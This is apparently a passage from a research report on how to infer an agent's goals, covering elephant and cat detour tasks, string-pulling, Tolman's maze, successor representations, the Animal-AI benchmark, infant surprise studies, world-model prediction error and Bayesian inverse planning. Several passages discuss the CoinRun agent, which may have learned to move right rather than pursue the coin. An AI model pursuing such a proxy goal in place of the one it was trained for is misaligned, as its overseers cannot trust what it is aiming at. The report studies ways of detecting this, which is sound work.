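A recent study of elephants shows how to separate practised success from flexible success. Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, put fruit in a box fixed to a tree. Sixteen elephants learned to reach round a black box to its one open side. The researchers then gave them a transparent box with small holes in the front that let the smell out towards them. After first touching the box, the elephants took 1.5 seconds to get their trunks into the opening on the last practice trial and 1.2 seconds on the first trial with the transparent box. Despite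 the paper's title, the researchers think the elephants were more likely repeating a practised movement than resisting an impulse. Elephants rely less on sight than many animals, so the visible fruit may not have tempted them to reach straight for it.

When the researchers turned the box so that its open side faced a new direction, the average time rose from 2.2 to 8.2 seconds, then fell again over the next few trials. No elephant reached straight for the opening the first time it was on the left or right. The elephants touched the box, searched with their trunks and got the fruit. These slow trials are better evidence that they were acting to get the fruit than the fast trials with the transparent box, in which an old movement still worked. When that movement stopped working, the elephants replaced it with another that led to the same result.

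Speed was also uninformative in *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs* (Shajid Pyari, Vékony and colleagues, 2022), which tested 53 cats and 38 small dogs at a see-through, V-shaped fence. The dogs reached the food faster, improved over three trials and kept to the side that had worked before, while the cats often switched sides. An animal that wants the food could show either pattern, because repeating a route that works also gets it the food. The experimenters would have had to close the side each dog had been using to find out whether the dogs were attached to the food or to the route.

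The clearest case of an agent with a known goal failing to find a detour comes from a simulation. In *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, Edvardsen, Bicanski and Burgess (2019) programmed a navigator that always computed the direction of its goal and headed that way, turning aside for obstacles. A short step at an angle θ to the goal's direction brings the navigator closer by about cos θ times the step's length. It therefore gets closer whenever θ is less than 90 degrees, as when it slides along a slanted wall. When a wall curves around it, every way out leads further from the goal, and the navigator gets stuck.

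Edvardsen and colleagues then let the agent recall places it had visited and head for one of them first. With these subgoals, it got out. The programmers had given both versions the same final goal, so an observer who took getting stuck as a sign of indifference to the goal would have been wrong about the first version.

### Pulling a string to get what is on the end

In a means-end task, the subject has to act on one thing to get another. In string-pulling, an experimenter hangs food from a perch on a long string, and a bird has to pull up a length of string, hold it down with a foot and pull again, several times. In a support problem, the food is out of reach but lies on a cloth that the subject can pull. Both tasks are also used with human infants. They separate the means from the end more clearly than a fence does, because a hungry bird has little reason to pull up string unless food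 comes with it.

To check whether the subject understands the connection, experimenters usually add a useless alternative. One cloth has food on it and another has food just beside it, or two strings cross so that the end nearest the food belongs to the string that isn't attached to it. An animal that pulls whatever is closest to the food will often choose wrongly.

An animal can also succeed without understanding the connection. A bird that tugs at a string by chance sees the food come nearer, which may be enough to make it tug again. New Caledonian crows, which make tools, readily pull up food while they can watch it approach, but do much worse when experimenters prevent them from seeing it move, so many of them seem to depend on visual feedback. This is evidence against their having worked out the solution in advance, but not against their wanting the food, since seeing it come closer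 would hardly keep a bird pulling if the food had no value to it. Here again, an animal with an ordinary goal can do badly on a test of how well it understands the means to that goal.

### Tolman's shortcut

The psychologist Edward Tolman made the strongest early claim about flexible routes, which was that rats have a cognitive map. *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* describes such a map as a representation of routes and relationships that an animal uses to decide where to go. An animal with this map should be able to take a shortcut over ground it has never crossed. In the 1940s, Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a winding runway to food. They then blocked the runway and offered 18 new paths that spread out from the platform like rays, so the apparatus is called the sunburst maze. Many rats took a path that pointed towards the food.

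Textbooks and lectures have used this result for decades, but the design had a flaw. The only light in the room was a lamp behind the food. A rat with a map of the room and a rat that walked towards the light would have chosen the same path, so the result does not show whether the rats had a map.

A meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, also found that the result replicated poorly and that there was little evidence for shortcuts. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, people did not show the effect in a virtual copy of the maze either. In three further experiments in *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies* (2022), people followed the route they had learned or headed for the light.

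This is a serious problem for a theory of maps. It matters less for inferring goals, because an animal can find another way to the food by exploring, without knowing beforehand where it leads.

### Stored forecasts and blocked routes

How an agent copes with a blocked route depends on what it has stored. A model-based learner that finds a gap in its path can delete one connection from its model and recompute. A model-free learner has to correct the stored value of each place along the old route, one experience at a time. In between are the learners that store forecasts of how often they will visit each situation. Researchers call this table of forecasts the successor representation. Its entries are

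M(s, s′) = E[1(s₁ = s′) + γ1(s₂ = s′) + γ²1(s₃ = s′) + …].

s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the situations the agent will be in after one, two and three steps, each 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is then in s′ and 0 if it isn't, and E is the average over what might happen. Later visits to s′ count for less.

Suppose an agent always walks from A through B to food at C, and γ is 0.9. It reaches C on its second step, so M(A, C) = 0.9. If the food is worth 10, the value of A is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent learns that the food is now worth 2, it can immediately recompute the value of A as 1.8.

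Now suppose that the food keeps its value but a barrier closes the way from B to C. The agent corrects its forecasts only as it moves, using

M(s, C) ← M(s, C) + α[1(s′ = C) + γM(s′, C) − M(s, C)],

where s′ is the next situation and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.5, turning back from B to A lowers M(B, C) from 1 to 0.905. Walking to B again lowers M(A, C) from 0.9 to about 0.86. The agent has now met the barrier twice and the value of A is still about 8.6, as if the food were nearly as accessible as before.

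*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) likewise explains in general terms that these learners adapt well when rewards change but slowly when actions have new consequences, because the old consequences are built into their forecasts. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, they may also fail to adapt if a reward appears somewhere their old policy rarely took them. Still, combining devaluation with a blocked route can separate the three kinds of learner better than either test alone.

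### Rats, people and simulated learners in one maze

In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested which kind of learner animals resemble. They built a square floor from 100 removable sections and called it the Tartarus maze. Nine rats got chocolate milk for finding an unmarked place on the floor and waiting there for five seconds. Eighteen people did the same in virtual reality for a gold star worth money. After the rats and people had trained on the complete floor, the researchers removed sections to leave gaps that neither could cross. They used 25 layouts in turn, with ten trials on each from different starting points and 45 seconds per trial.

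Rats and people both adapted well, and some of each took a nearly ideal route on their first attempt at a new layout. People reached the goal more often overall, but rats did better on three of the layouts.

The simulated learners started with correct values for the complete floor, then faced the same layouts. Model-free learners tended to stay in the area their old route led to, and often failed when the new route took them away from the goal. Learners with a successor representation made similar mistakes at first but avoided dead ends after a few trials. Model-based learners reached the goal most often.

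De Cothi and colleagues then asked which learner would have been most likely to make the moves each rat or person made. They forced each simulated learner to follow the subject's path. At each step, they used Boltzmann rationality to convert the learner's values into probabilities for the available moves, and noted the probability of the move the subject had chosen. Multiplying these probabilities gives the path's likelihood under that learner. The researchers set each learner's learning rate and discount factor to maximize this likelihood.

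Of the three learners, the successor representation fitted best for both species. The natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio against the model-based learner was 538 for people and 225 for rats. Against the model-free learner, it was 1,911 for people and 842 for rats. These margins are very large, but they grow with the number of recorded moves, so they show which learner fits better, not how well it fits. The successor representation was the best fit in 70 per cent of human trials and 60 per cent of rat trials.

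Comparing the shapes of the routes also favoured the successor representation overall, but in the first five trials on a new layout, people's routes were closer to the model-based learner's. People may plan while a layout is new, then save effort by relying on stored forecasts once they know it.

Success rates alone would have been misleading. People's success rate was closest to that of the model-based learner, and only their individual moves showed that a different learner matched them better. Similarly, two artificial agents may solve the same number of detours in different ways, and they will then fail in different places.

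All of this analysis assumes the goal is known. The researchers rewarded every simulated learner for reaching the same place, then asked how each subject was trying to get there. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that rats also prefer routes that feel safe from predators and places where they can groom, and that this may be why the models fitted rats less well than they fitted people. A rat that runs along the edge of the floor could be a poor navigator heading for the milk or a good one avoiding open ground. Comparing three learners with the same goal can't distinguish between these two explanations.

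### Animal tests for artificial agents

Animal-AI tests artificial agents on tasks of this kind. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a walled arena with simulated physics, where the agent sees from ground level and gains or loses points by touching coloured balls and zones. The test collection has 300 tasks, each with three variants, for a total of 900. The tasks are grouped into ten levels, from picking up food in the open to using tools.

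The tasks are based largely on animal experiments. In a version of string-pulling, the agent must use a U-shaped block to drag a reward out of a zone that ends the trial with a penalty. In support problems, the reward sits out of reach on top of movable blocks. The designers can also black out the agent's view for chosen periods, so they could repeat the visual-feedback test from the crow experiments.

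Voudouris and colleagues trained two agents for 25 million steps on one variant of every task and tested them on all 900. One used Dreamer-v3, the version of Dreamer that later appeared in *Nature*, and the other used PPO, a common model-free algorithm. The table compares them with the two best entries in the 2019 competition, a hand-written rule that steers by the distance to nearby objects, and 59 children who played some of the tasks.

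| Player | Odds of passing a task, relative to random actions | Place among 64 in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6 to 10 | 47 | did not compete |
| Trrrrr | 22 | 1st |
| ironbar | 22 | 2nd |
| Dreamer-v3 | 6.5 | would have been 25th |
| Hand-written rule | 6.2 | would have been 27th |
| PPO | 0.6 | would have been 61st |

Dreamer beat random actions in four of the ten levels, but not in those with detours, support problems or tools, even though it had practised on a variant of every task. It probably didn't ignore food behind obstacles for lack of interest, because it beat random actions at collecting food in the open. PPO did no better than random actions overall, yet both winning entries were customised versions of PPO. Their designers had trained them on other tasks and with sharper images, in one case for 70 million steps. The gap between first place and 61st is therefore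 due more to preparation than to the basic learning algorithm, and nothing suggests that it is due to the agents' goals.

An experiment on the detour tasks alone shows this more clearly. The best entry in 2019 had solved 12 of the 36 tasks, and the ten best averaged 12 per cent. Lehuger and Crosby (2021), in *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments*, trained agents in X-shaped mazes with transparent walls, where they could see food but had to move away from it to reach it. Besides the food reward, the agents got a small curiosity bonus for views they had failed to predict. In earlier trials, an agent without this bonus could not get through the training mazes.

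Lehuger and Crosby compared three ways of compressing the agent's view before calculating the bonus. Agents using a network trained in advance on pictures of the arena solved 94 per cent of the training mazes and 46 per cent of the detours in the test collection, some of which had kinds of wall the agents had never seen. Agents solved 38 per cent of the test detours with a network that had learned to compress the view by predicting the agent's own actions, and 29 per cent with a random network. All three groups got the same reward for food but differed in how usefully they explored. An observer with only the test scores might have thought that one group wanted food more than another.

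Language models have also taken these tests. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), models that controlled the Animal-AI agent passed some of the simplest tasks, but did worse than children and did not beat the ten best competition entries at any level. Models have improved greatly since, so these scores are out of date. A newer test, *CheeseBench* (2026), bases each task on a published rodent experiment. The model receives no task-specific instructions, only a numerical reward, so its situation is more like that of a rat in a new apparatus.

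*Just aware enough* (2026) recommends using a set of tasks for each ability. A system may pass a single task with a narrow trick, or the task may suit it so badly that a real ability doesn't show. This is good advice for detour tests too, and the frog at the narrow and wide fences illustrates both problems.

### Putting rival goals behind different barriers

Detour and means-end tasks mostly measure how competently and flexibly an agent pursues a goal that the experimenter has assumed. A small change in the design would let them test whether the agent has that goal.

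For the mouse agent whose cheese was always in the top left corner during training, the experimenter first leaves the cheese there and blocks the direct route with barriers in shapes the mouse didn't see in training. Success shows that the mouse can get around these barriers, whether it wants the cheese or the corner. The experimenter should also run the mouse with the same barriers around an empty patch of floor, to find out how often it ends up behind one by accident.

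In the test itself, the cheese and the corner are in different places, each behind one of those barriers. The two detours should be about equally long and start in different directions. The experimenter varies the starting point, the position of the cheese and the barriers from trial to trial, so that no fixed series of moves always leads to either place. If the mouse keeps getting round the barrier to the cheese, and reaches the cheese much more often than the corner, the cheese explains its movements better than the corner does. The evidence would be stronger if the mouse did this even when the way to the corner was open.

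This design works only if the agent can manage the detours, and it may be impossible to ensure that the CoinRun agent can. To learn whether its goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level or just to move right, an experimenter could build a wall that the agent can pass only by going left first. If the agent went back, found the way round and carried on to the end, that would be good evidence that its goal is to reach the end. But the levels it trained on gave it little reason to go left. If it kept running into the wall, it might have no goal beyond moving right, or it might have the goal of reaching the end but not have learned how to turn back. Teaching it to go left would mean more training, which could change the goal the experimenter was trying to find.

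## What does the agent's surprise show?

A subject needs much less skill to show surprise than to make a detour. The experimenter sets up an expectation, breaks it and watches the reaction, so the method is suitable even for infants who cannot yet crawl.

Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. It usually begins with habituation, in which the infant sees the same event repeatedly until it loses interest. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) repeated an event until an infant's average looking time over two consecutive trials had fallen to half its average over the first two. The infant then sees two kinds of test event. The expected event looks rather different from the repeated one but fits what the infant should have concluded from it, while the unexpected event looks much like the repeated one but doesn't fit. If infants look longer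 at the unexpected event, a general liking for new sights is a poor explanation, because the expected event looked less like the repeated one.

### Whose goal is it?

The psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998 to study how infants understand reaching. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, describes the experiment. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it took a new path to the ball. They had apparently expected the hand to go for the same toy rather than the same place. Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) report in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* that when a rod replaced the hand, infants instead looked longer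 at the new path.

György Gergely and colleagues had used the method in 1995 to study expectations about efficiency. Twelve-month-old infants watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then took the obstacle away. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped than when it went straight across, even though the jump was the movement they had already seen. Infants who had first watched the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference.

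Woodward's swap is a distinguishing test because it separates two possible goals of the reach, the ball and the left-hand side. But these experiments measure what infants believe about someone else's goal. An infant who would much rather have the bear could still be surprised to see the hand reach for it. To learn an infant's own goal, an experimenter has to change something that matters to the infant.

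### Swapping the reward

One way to do this is to show the subject one reward and let it find another. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh hid a piece of banana while a macaque watched, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Macaques that would eat lettuce at other times rejected it and became aggressive. Smith, Lambert and Seed (2026), in *Quantifying ‘surprise’ in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)*, cite this as one of the few reports of frustration in animals after such a swap.

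We can learn more from the rejection than from a long stare. A macaque that only remembered the banana might have inspected the lettuce with interest and then eaten it. Turning down edible food suggests that the macaque had wanted the banana more.

Psychologists have also measured the effect over many trials. In successive negative contrast, an animal used to a large reward starts getting a small one, and for a time it works less than an animal that has only ever had the small one. Both now get the same reward, so the difference must come from what the first animal had before. The opposite effect is much harder to find. In some early experiments, rodents ran faster down a runway after their reward increased, but Smith and colleagues know of no evidence for this kind of elation in animals since then. In one experiment, rhesus macaques reacted badly to offers that were better than expected.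 A bad reaction to a swap is therefore weak evidence of disappointment unless the experimenter has also tried the swap in the other direction.

Smith and colleagues tried both directions with 19 capuchin monkeys at Edinburgh Zoo. Choice tests had shown that all of them liked maize least and that 18 liked raisins best. In each trial, an experimenter dropped a piece of food into a small wooden tower on a bed of wood shavings, where a hidden shelf caught it. The experimenter then removed the tower, and the monkey could dig up another piece already buried in the shavings. In two of the four trials, the monkey found the kind of food it had seen fall. In the other two, it saw its favourite fall but found maize, or saw maize fall but found its favourite.

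The swaps had no detectable effect on how long the monkeys dug, how soon they ate or how much they handled the towers afterwards. The monkeys took longer to eat maize than their favourite food, whichever food they had seen go in. Six monkeys left the maize uneaten after seeing maize go in, and only four did so after seeing their favourite go in. From Tinklepaugh's result, we would expect the reverse.

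The monkeys clearly had a preference, so their lack of surprise doesn't mean they were indifferent to what they found. Each had only two demonstrations of the tower before the test, so they may not have formed a firm expectation. They also ate raisins every day, so losing one may not have mattered much. Of the 19 monkeys, 15 had taken part in an earlier experiment with a larger box, in which capuchins did search more after a swap. Even the slow eating may have another explanation, since maize looks more like wood shavings than a raisin does. As with the mice that rarely drank in the T-maze, the procedure may not have worked on these animals.

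### What a longer look can mean

Infants seldom show surprise by refusing a toy or attacking the experimenter, so researchers rely on how long they look. Wilson, Bethell and Nawroth (2023), in *The use of gaze to study cognition*, point out that researchers have interpreted a longer look as a sign of preference, interest, novelty, surprise or even anxiety. The interpretation depends on the design of the experiment, even though the behaviour is the same.

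In a much-cited 1985 experiment, five-month-old infants saw a screen swing back towards a box. They looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the space the box occupied than when it stopped against the box. The experimenters concluded that infants know a hidden object still exists. Critics replied that the screen moved further in the first case, and that infants may have looked longer because they like to watch movement. Infants can also still prefer familiar events after habituation, and will then look longer at an unexpected event just because it resembles the ones they saw earlier.

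Dunn and Bremner tested whether looking time can separate surprise from novelty. They habituated 20 six-month-old infants to a hand placing a toy, either a hedgehog or a snail, behind a screen, which then dropped to show the toy. Half the infants next saw the hand place the other toy and the screen drop to show it, which was new but possible. The other half saw the hand place the familiar toy, but the screen dropped to show the other one. Looking time rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

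The two groups did differ in how often the infants looked at their parent. After the impossible change, these looks rose from an average of 0.38 to 1.88 per trial. After the possible change, they averaged 1.1, not significantly more than before. Dunn and Bremner conclude that social looking is the better measure of a broken expectation. Each group had only ten infants, so the result needs to be replicated. It also does not show what the infants wanted. The researchers had chosen these two toys because other infants preferred neither, so an infant who saw a hedgehog turn into a snail had no reason to feel that it had lost something.

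Critics have not ruled out that looking time sometimes measures surprise. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants of three to four months looked longer at an impossible event without any habituation beforehand, so habituation cannot have caused the difference. Infants also handle surprising objects in ways that fit what surprised them. Smith and colleagues mention infants who dropped objects that had seemed to float and banged objects that had seemed to pass through a wall. A general liking for novelty would not explain why they chose those actions.

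Dogs have given less consistent results. Gedai and colleagues had each dog watch either a person or a small moving device approach the same one of two objects ten times, then swapped the objects' positions. Before the actor turned towards either object, the dogs looked longer at the one it had approached before. They also looked longer at that object when the actor took its old route, which now led to the other one. If the original object had merely become more interesting, the dogs should also have looked longer at it when the actor went there, but in those trials they looked at both objects about equally.

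However, the result was the same for every actor, including a device that had at first given the dogs no sign that it could start moving by itself. The researchers suggest that the dogs changed their minds once they saw it do so. Without a comparison actor to which dogs attribute no goal, it is hard to tell whether they were attributing goals at all. In the trials used to measure looks after the turn, the dogs had also already seen the actor make the same move at least once, so it should have surprised them less. In an earlier study, dogs seemed to expect a person, but not a box, to keep to the same object. In another, which used videos, they seemed to expect both a person and an inanimate actor to return to the same place.

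### Surprise as a number

If an artificial agent has a world model, an experimenter can calculate its surprise instead of inferring it from looking time, as with infants. This surprise is the prediction error, the distance between the observation the world model predicted and the one that follows.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a fairly small world model of this kind. One network, the encoder, compresses each camera image into a list of 192 numbers, z. A second network takes the current list and the agent's action and predicts the next list, ẑ. The error is

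‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Training makes this error small on recordings of ordinary behaviour while keeping the encoder from giving every image the same list. The recordings contain no rewards.

The researchers then altered recordings from three simulated settings, in which an agent moved between two rooms, pushed a block or handled a cube with a robot arm. When objects suddenly jumped to random places, the error rose significantly in all three. When an object abruptly changed colour, the error rose less, and not significantly. Maes and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. But the error depends on what information the encoder keeps. If the 192 numbers carry little information about colour, a colour change can't produce much error.

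Colour mattered more in outdoor footage. Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, trained the same kind of model on about 31,000 frames from farm robots made by Aigen, Khan's employer. The test clips contained sudden jumps, reversed motion, abrupt changes in brightness or swapped colours. Swapped colours raised the average error by 0.092 over ordinary clips, and brightness changes raised it by 0.114. When the model had also learned from depth images during training, the increases were 0.135 and 0.247. Both versions identified altered clips correctly only 78.7 per cent of the time. Khan did not use either version to control a robot, so the study shows which changes the models fail to predict but not how a robot would respond to them.

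A high error is also ambiguous if it is averaged over the whole picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible video departed from a matching possible one. They then compared the model's error there with its average error over everything it predicted. For a model early in its training on video from infants' head cameras, the two measures gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs (28.7 per cent). In 24 of these, only the local error was higher for the impossible video, and in 19, only the overall error was.

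That model showed little understanding of physics by either measure, since both gave the wrong verdict on another 60 pairs. A second model shows the problem more clearly. On videos that tested whether objects move along continuous paths, it was right about 80 per cent of the time when judged by its overall error, but only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, when judged by the error where the impossible event took place. Most of its apparent understanding came from errors elsewhere in the picture. If an experimenter swaps the object a robot is about to pick up and the robot's prediction error rises, the experimenter should first check whether the error rose at that object.

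### Machines that watch other agents

Gandhi and colleagues turned the infant experiments into a test for machines. Each episode of their Baby Intuitions Benchmark shows a network eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, followed by an expected and an unexpected ending. The network passes if its largest prediction error is greater for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One task copies Woodward's swap and another the removal of Gergely's obstacle. Others test whether the network predicts that a new agent will share the first one's preference, that an agent will settle for its second choice when walls enclose its first, and that an agent will fetch a key only when it needs one.

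The first three networks had trained on thousands of simpler videos, and they predicted short routes well. On the preference task, two performed at about chance and usually predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object. The third scored 26 per cent because it usually predicted that the shape would return to the same place, where the other object now was.

Later models did better. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold used a video transformer, which matched infants more closely but still made revealing errors. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) gave their network a description of the objects in each frame and the spatial relations between them. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues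 (2022) hand-wrote a model that works out which goal would make the movements sensible. The table gives each model's percentage of correct verdicts, and the last column shows whether 11-month-old infants looked longer at the unexpected ending.

| Task | Best of the first three networks | Hein and Diepold | Bortoletto and colleagues | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, new place | 48 | 81 | 49 | 100 | Yes |
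| New agent | 50 | 49 | 75 | 99 | No |
| Preferred object out of reach | 82 | 86 | 86 | 100 | No |
| Efficient routes | 89 | 77 | 95 | 96 | Yes, if the agent had been efficient before |
| Key needed or not | 80 | 85 | 72 | 99 | No |

The hand-written model's near-perfect scores are not quite comparable with the others. It received the positions of the objects directly, and its designers tuned its final outputs on artificial examples, which is why Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Its designers also built in the idea that agents have preferences, which the networks had to learn from videos.

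The infant results come from *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), which tested infants over video calls. In both experiments, infants looked longer when the shape went to a different object and when it took a needlessly long route. The first effect was only just significant in the larger experiment (p = 0.049). Infants showed no reliable difference in the other tasks, perhaps because a new agent attracts attention by itself and because the infants had never used such a key. A machine can therefore score well above chance on a task where infants did not reliably show the expected response.

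Like Woodward's experiment, the benchmark tests how an observer understands another agent's goal. It does not show what the network wants, or whether it wants anything. It still matters for goal inference because a tester might one day use such a network to watch other agents and report their goals. A network that confuses an object with its usual location would be poor at identifying the CoinRun agent's goal, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

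### Errors about the world and errors about reward

A user gives LeWorldModel a picture of the outcome to aim for, and the program searches for actions that its world model predicts will lead to something similar. Changing the picture changes the goal but not the world model, so an object that jumped across the room after the same action would produce just as much prediction error. The error therefore shows what the model predicted about the world, but not which goal the program was pursuing.

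A different error does bear on motivation. Suppose three AI agents have opened the same kind of box many times, finding a banana nine times out of ten and lettuce the rest of the time. Their world models are identical and give lettuce a probability of 0.1. But the agents were trained with different point values for the two foods, and each learned to value the foods accordingly. All three now open a box and find lettuce.

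A common measure of surprise at an event with probability p is −log₂ p, in units called bits. For lettuce this is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, whichever agent opened the box. The error in predicted reward, called the reward-prediction error, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the reward the agent expected before opening the box, r is the reward it gets, V(s′) is the reward it expects afterwards, and γ is the discount applied to V(s′). Sarsa uses almost the same quantity to update its stored values. Here the trial ends when the box opens, so V(s′) is zero and the error is r − V(s). For the first agent, V(s) is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and the error is 2 − 9.2 = −7.2.

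| Points for banana | Points for lettuce | Reward expected | Surprise at lettuce | Reward-prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 3.3 bits | −7.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.3 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 3.3 bits | +7.2 |

The surprise column shows that all the agents believed the box would probably hold a banana. Only the last column shows that the first agent valued the banana more, the second had no preference and the third valued the lettuce more. The sign in that column shows whether the change was for the better or the worse, which an experimenter can't learn from looking time or the error in predicting an image.

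The calculation can mislead if r comes from the designers' reward function, which may not match what the agent values. Suppose the CoinRun agent arrives at the right-hand wall and the experimenter has removed the coin. The agent's value function estimated a high reward there and the game now gives none, so δ is strongly negative, as if the agent had expected the coin. But Langosco and colleagues found that the estimate was about as high without a coin in view as with one. The experimenter should instead compare the agent's own estimate just before and just after the change comes into view. Removing the coin barely changes that estimate, but removing the wall might change it a lot.

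Even the agent's own estimate is only indirect evidence of its goal, because its policy may not act on that estimate. The CoinRun agent's policy did not when the agent met the permeable wall. The two kinds of error are also hard to separate in agents trained on curiosity, like some of those in the virtual chick chamber, because training rewarded them for failing to predict the next image.

### When there is nothing to measure

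Many trained policies come with neither signal. Algorithms such as PPO use a value function to improve the policy, but the policy can run without it afterwards. Dreamer trains its policy inside a world model, and Maes and colleagues note that policies trained this way don't need the world model after training. A robot that learned by copying human demonstrations may never have had a value function. The policy's internal activity may still carry some information about expected reward, but the policy does not output a prediction that an experimenter could compare with what happens.

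If the developers have kept the value function or the world model, they can run it on recordings of the agent to calculate the errors. A tester without access to either could train a new world model on the same recordings, but the errors would then measure what the new model failed to predict, and the agent might have learned something different.

The tester could also swap the reward, as Tinklepaugh did, and watch what the agent does. If the agent has no memory, the result could be meaningless, as with a frozen agent in the devaluation test. An agent without memory will treat lettuce under a cup the same way whether it saw lettuce or banana put there, however strongly its training favoured bananas.

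## How can a goal be computed from observed movements?

A tester who has only a recording of an agent's movements can work out how probable each candidate goal is. The usual method is inverse planning. The tester runs a planner, which computes actions from a goal, once for each candidate goal and assigns higher probability to the goals whose plans better match what the agent did. This requires a list of candidate goals and an assumption about how the agent plans, but not the agent's value function or world model.

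### From actions back to goals

There are two ways to write the probability that an agent has a certain goal and also takes certain actions, and they must be equal:

P(goal | actions) × P(actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Dividing both sides by P(actions) gives Bayes' rule. P(actions) is the same for every candidate goal, so it makes no difference to the comparison between them, which leaves

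P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, or how probable the goal seemed before the agent moved. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable the recorded actions would be if the agent had that goal. The tester multiplies the two for each candidate, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

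The likelihood of a path, given a goal, comes from a planner. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses a planner in which every step has a cost until the goal is reached, so the best plan is the shortest route. Real agents make mistakes, so the planner follows Boltzmann rationality and takes an action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is the expected total from that action onwards. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it takes the efficient step more reliably. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives the likelihood of the whole path.

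### Wanting A or just going right

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with object A three steps to its right and object B three steps to its left. A step right leaves it two steps closer to A than a step left would. With a penalty of 1 per step and β = 1, an agent that wants A steps right with odds of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. By symmetry, an agent that wants B steps right with probability 0.12. A third hypothesis is that the agent habitually steps right, with probability 0.95, wherever the objects are.

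The tester starts with equal priors and sees the agent take two steps right. The likelihoods are 0.88² = 0.774 for A, 0.12² = 0.014 for B and 0.95² = 0.903 for the habit. Dividing each by their total, 1.691, gives the second row of the table. The tester then swaps the objects, puts the agent back in the centre and watches one more step.

| What the tester has seen | Wants A | Wants B | Always goes right |
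|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two steps right | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Two steps right, then a step right after the swap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Two steps right, then a step left after the swap | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The first two steps nearly rule out B as the agent's goal, but they hardly help to tell whether the agent wants A or is following the habit. A single step after the swap distinguishes these two explanations, whichever way the agent goes.

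Without the swap, the agent would have to take 27 steps right, or nine full trips to A, before the probability of the habit reached 0.89. Even then, the increase would come only from the tester's guess that an agent with a habit makes fewer mistakes than one with a goal. If the tester had assumed a probability of 0.95 for both, the habit and the goal would stay equally probable however many times the agent went right. The swap distinguishes a habit from a goal under either assumption. With 0.95 for both, one more step right after the swap would raise the probability of the habit to 0.95. The tester therefore learns more by changing the situation than by watching the same one for longer.

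These probabilities also depend on which candidates are on the list. Suppose the tester adds a fourth, that the agent wants to reach the right-hand end of the corridor whatever is there, and again assumes that it takes the efficient step with probability 0.88. After the same three steps, the probability of the habit falls from 0.89 to 0.52, and the new candidate gets 0.41. Swapping A and B again would not help much, because the habit and the new candidate both predict a step right every time. The tester would need a different intervention, such as the one suggested for the CoinRun agent, in which the route to the right-hand end starts by going left.

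### How people infer goals

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. They showed 16 people a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien. The animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the dot's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others.

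People drew different conclusions from the same route depending on whether the wall had a gap the dot could have gone through. When the dot went round a solid wall, they rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because the way round was the shortest route to both. When the wall had a gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

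In a second experiment, people saw the longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched routes to a single marked goal and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting place. The researchers compared these judgements with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that used only the dot's latest movement. The table gives the correlations.

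| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

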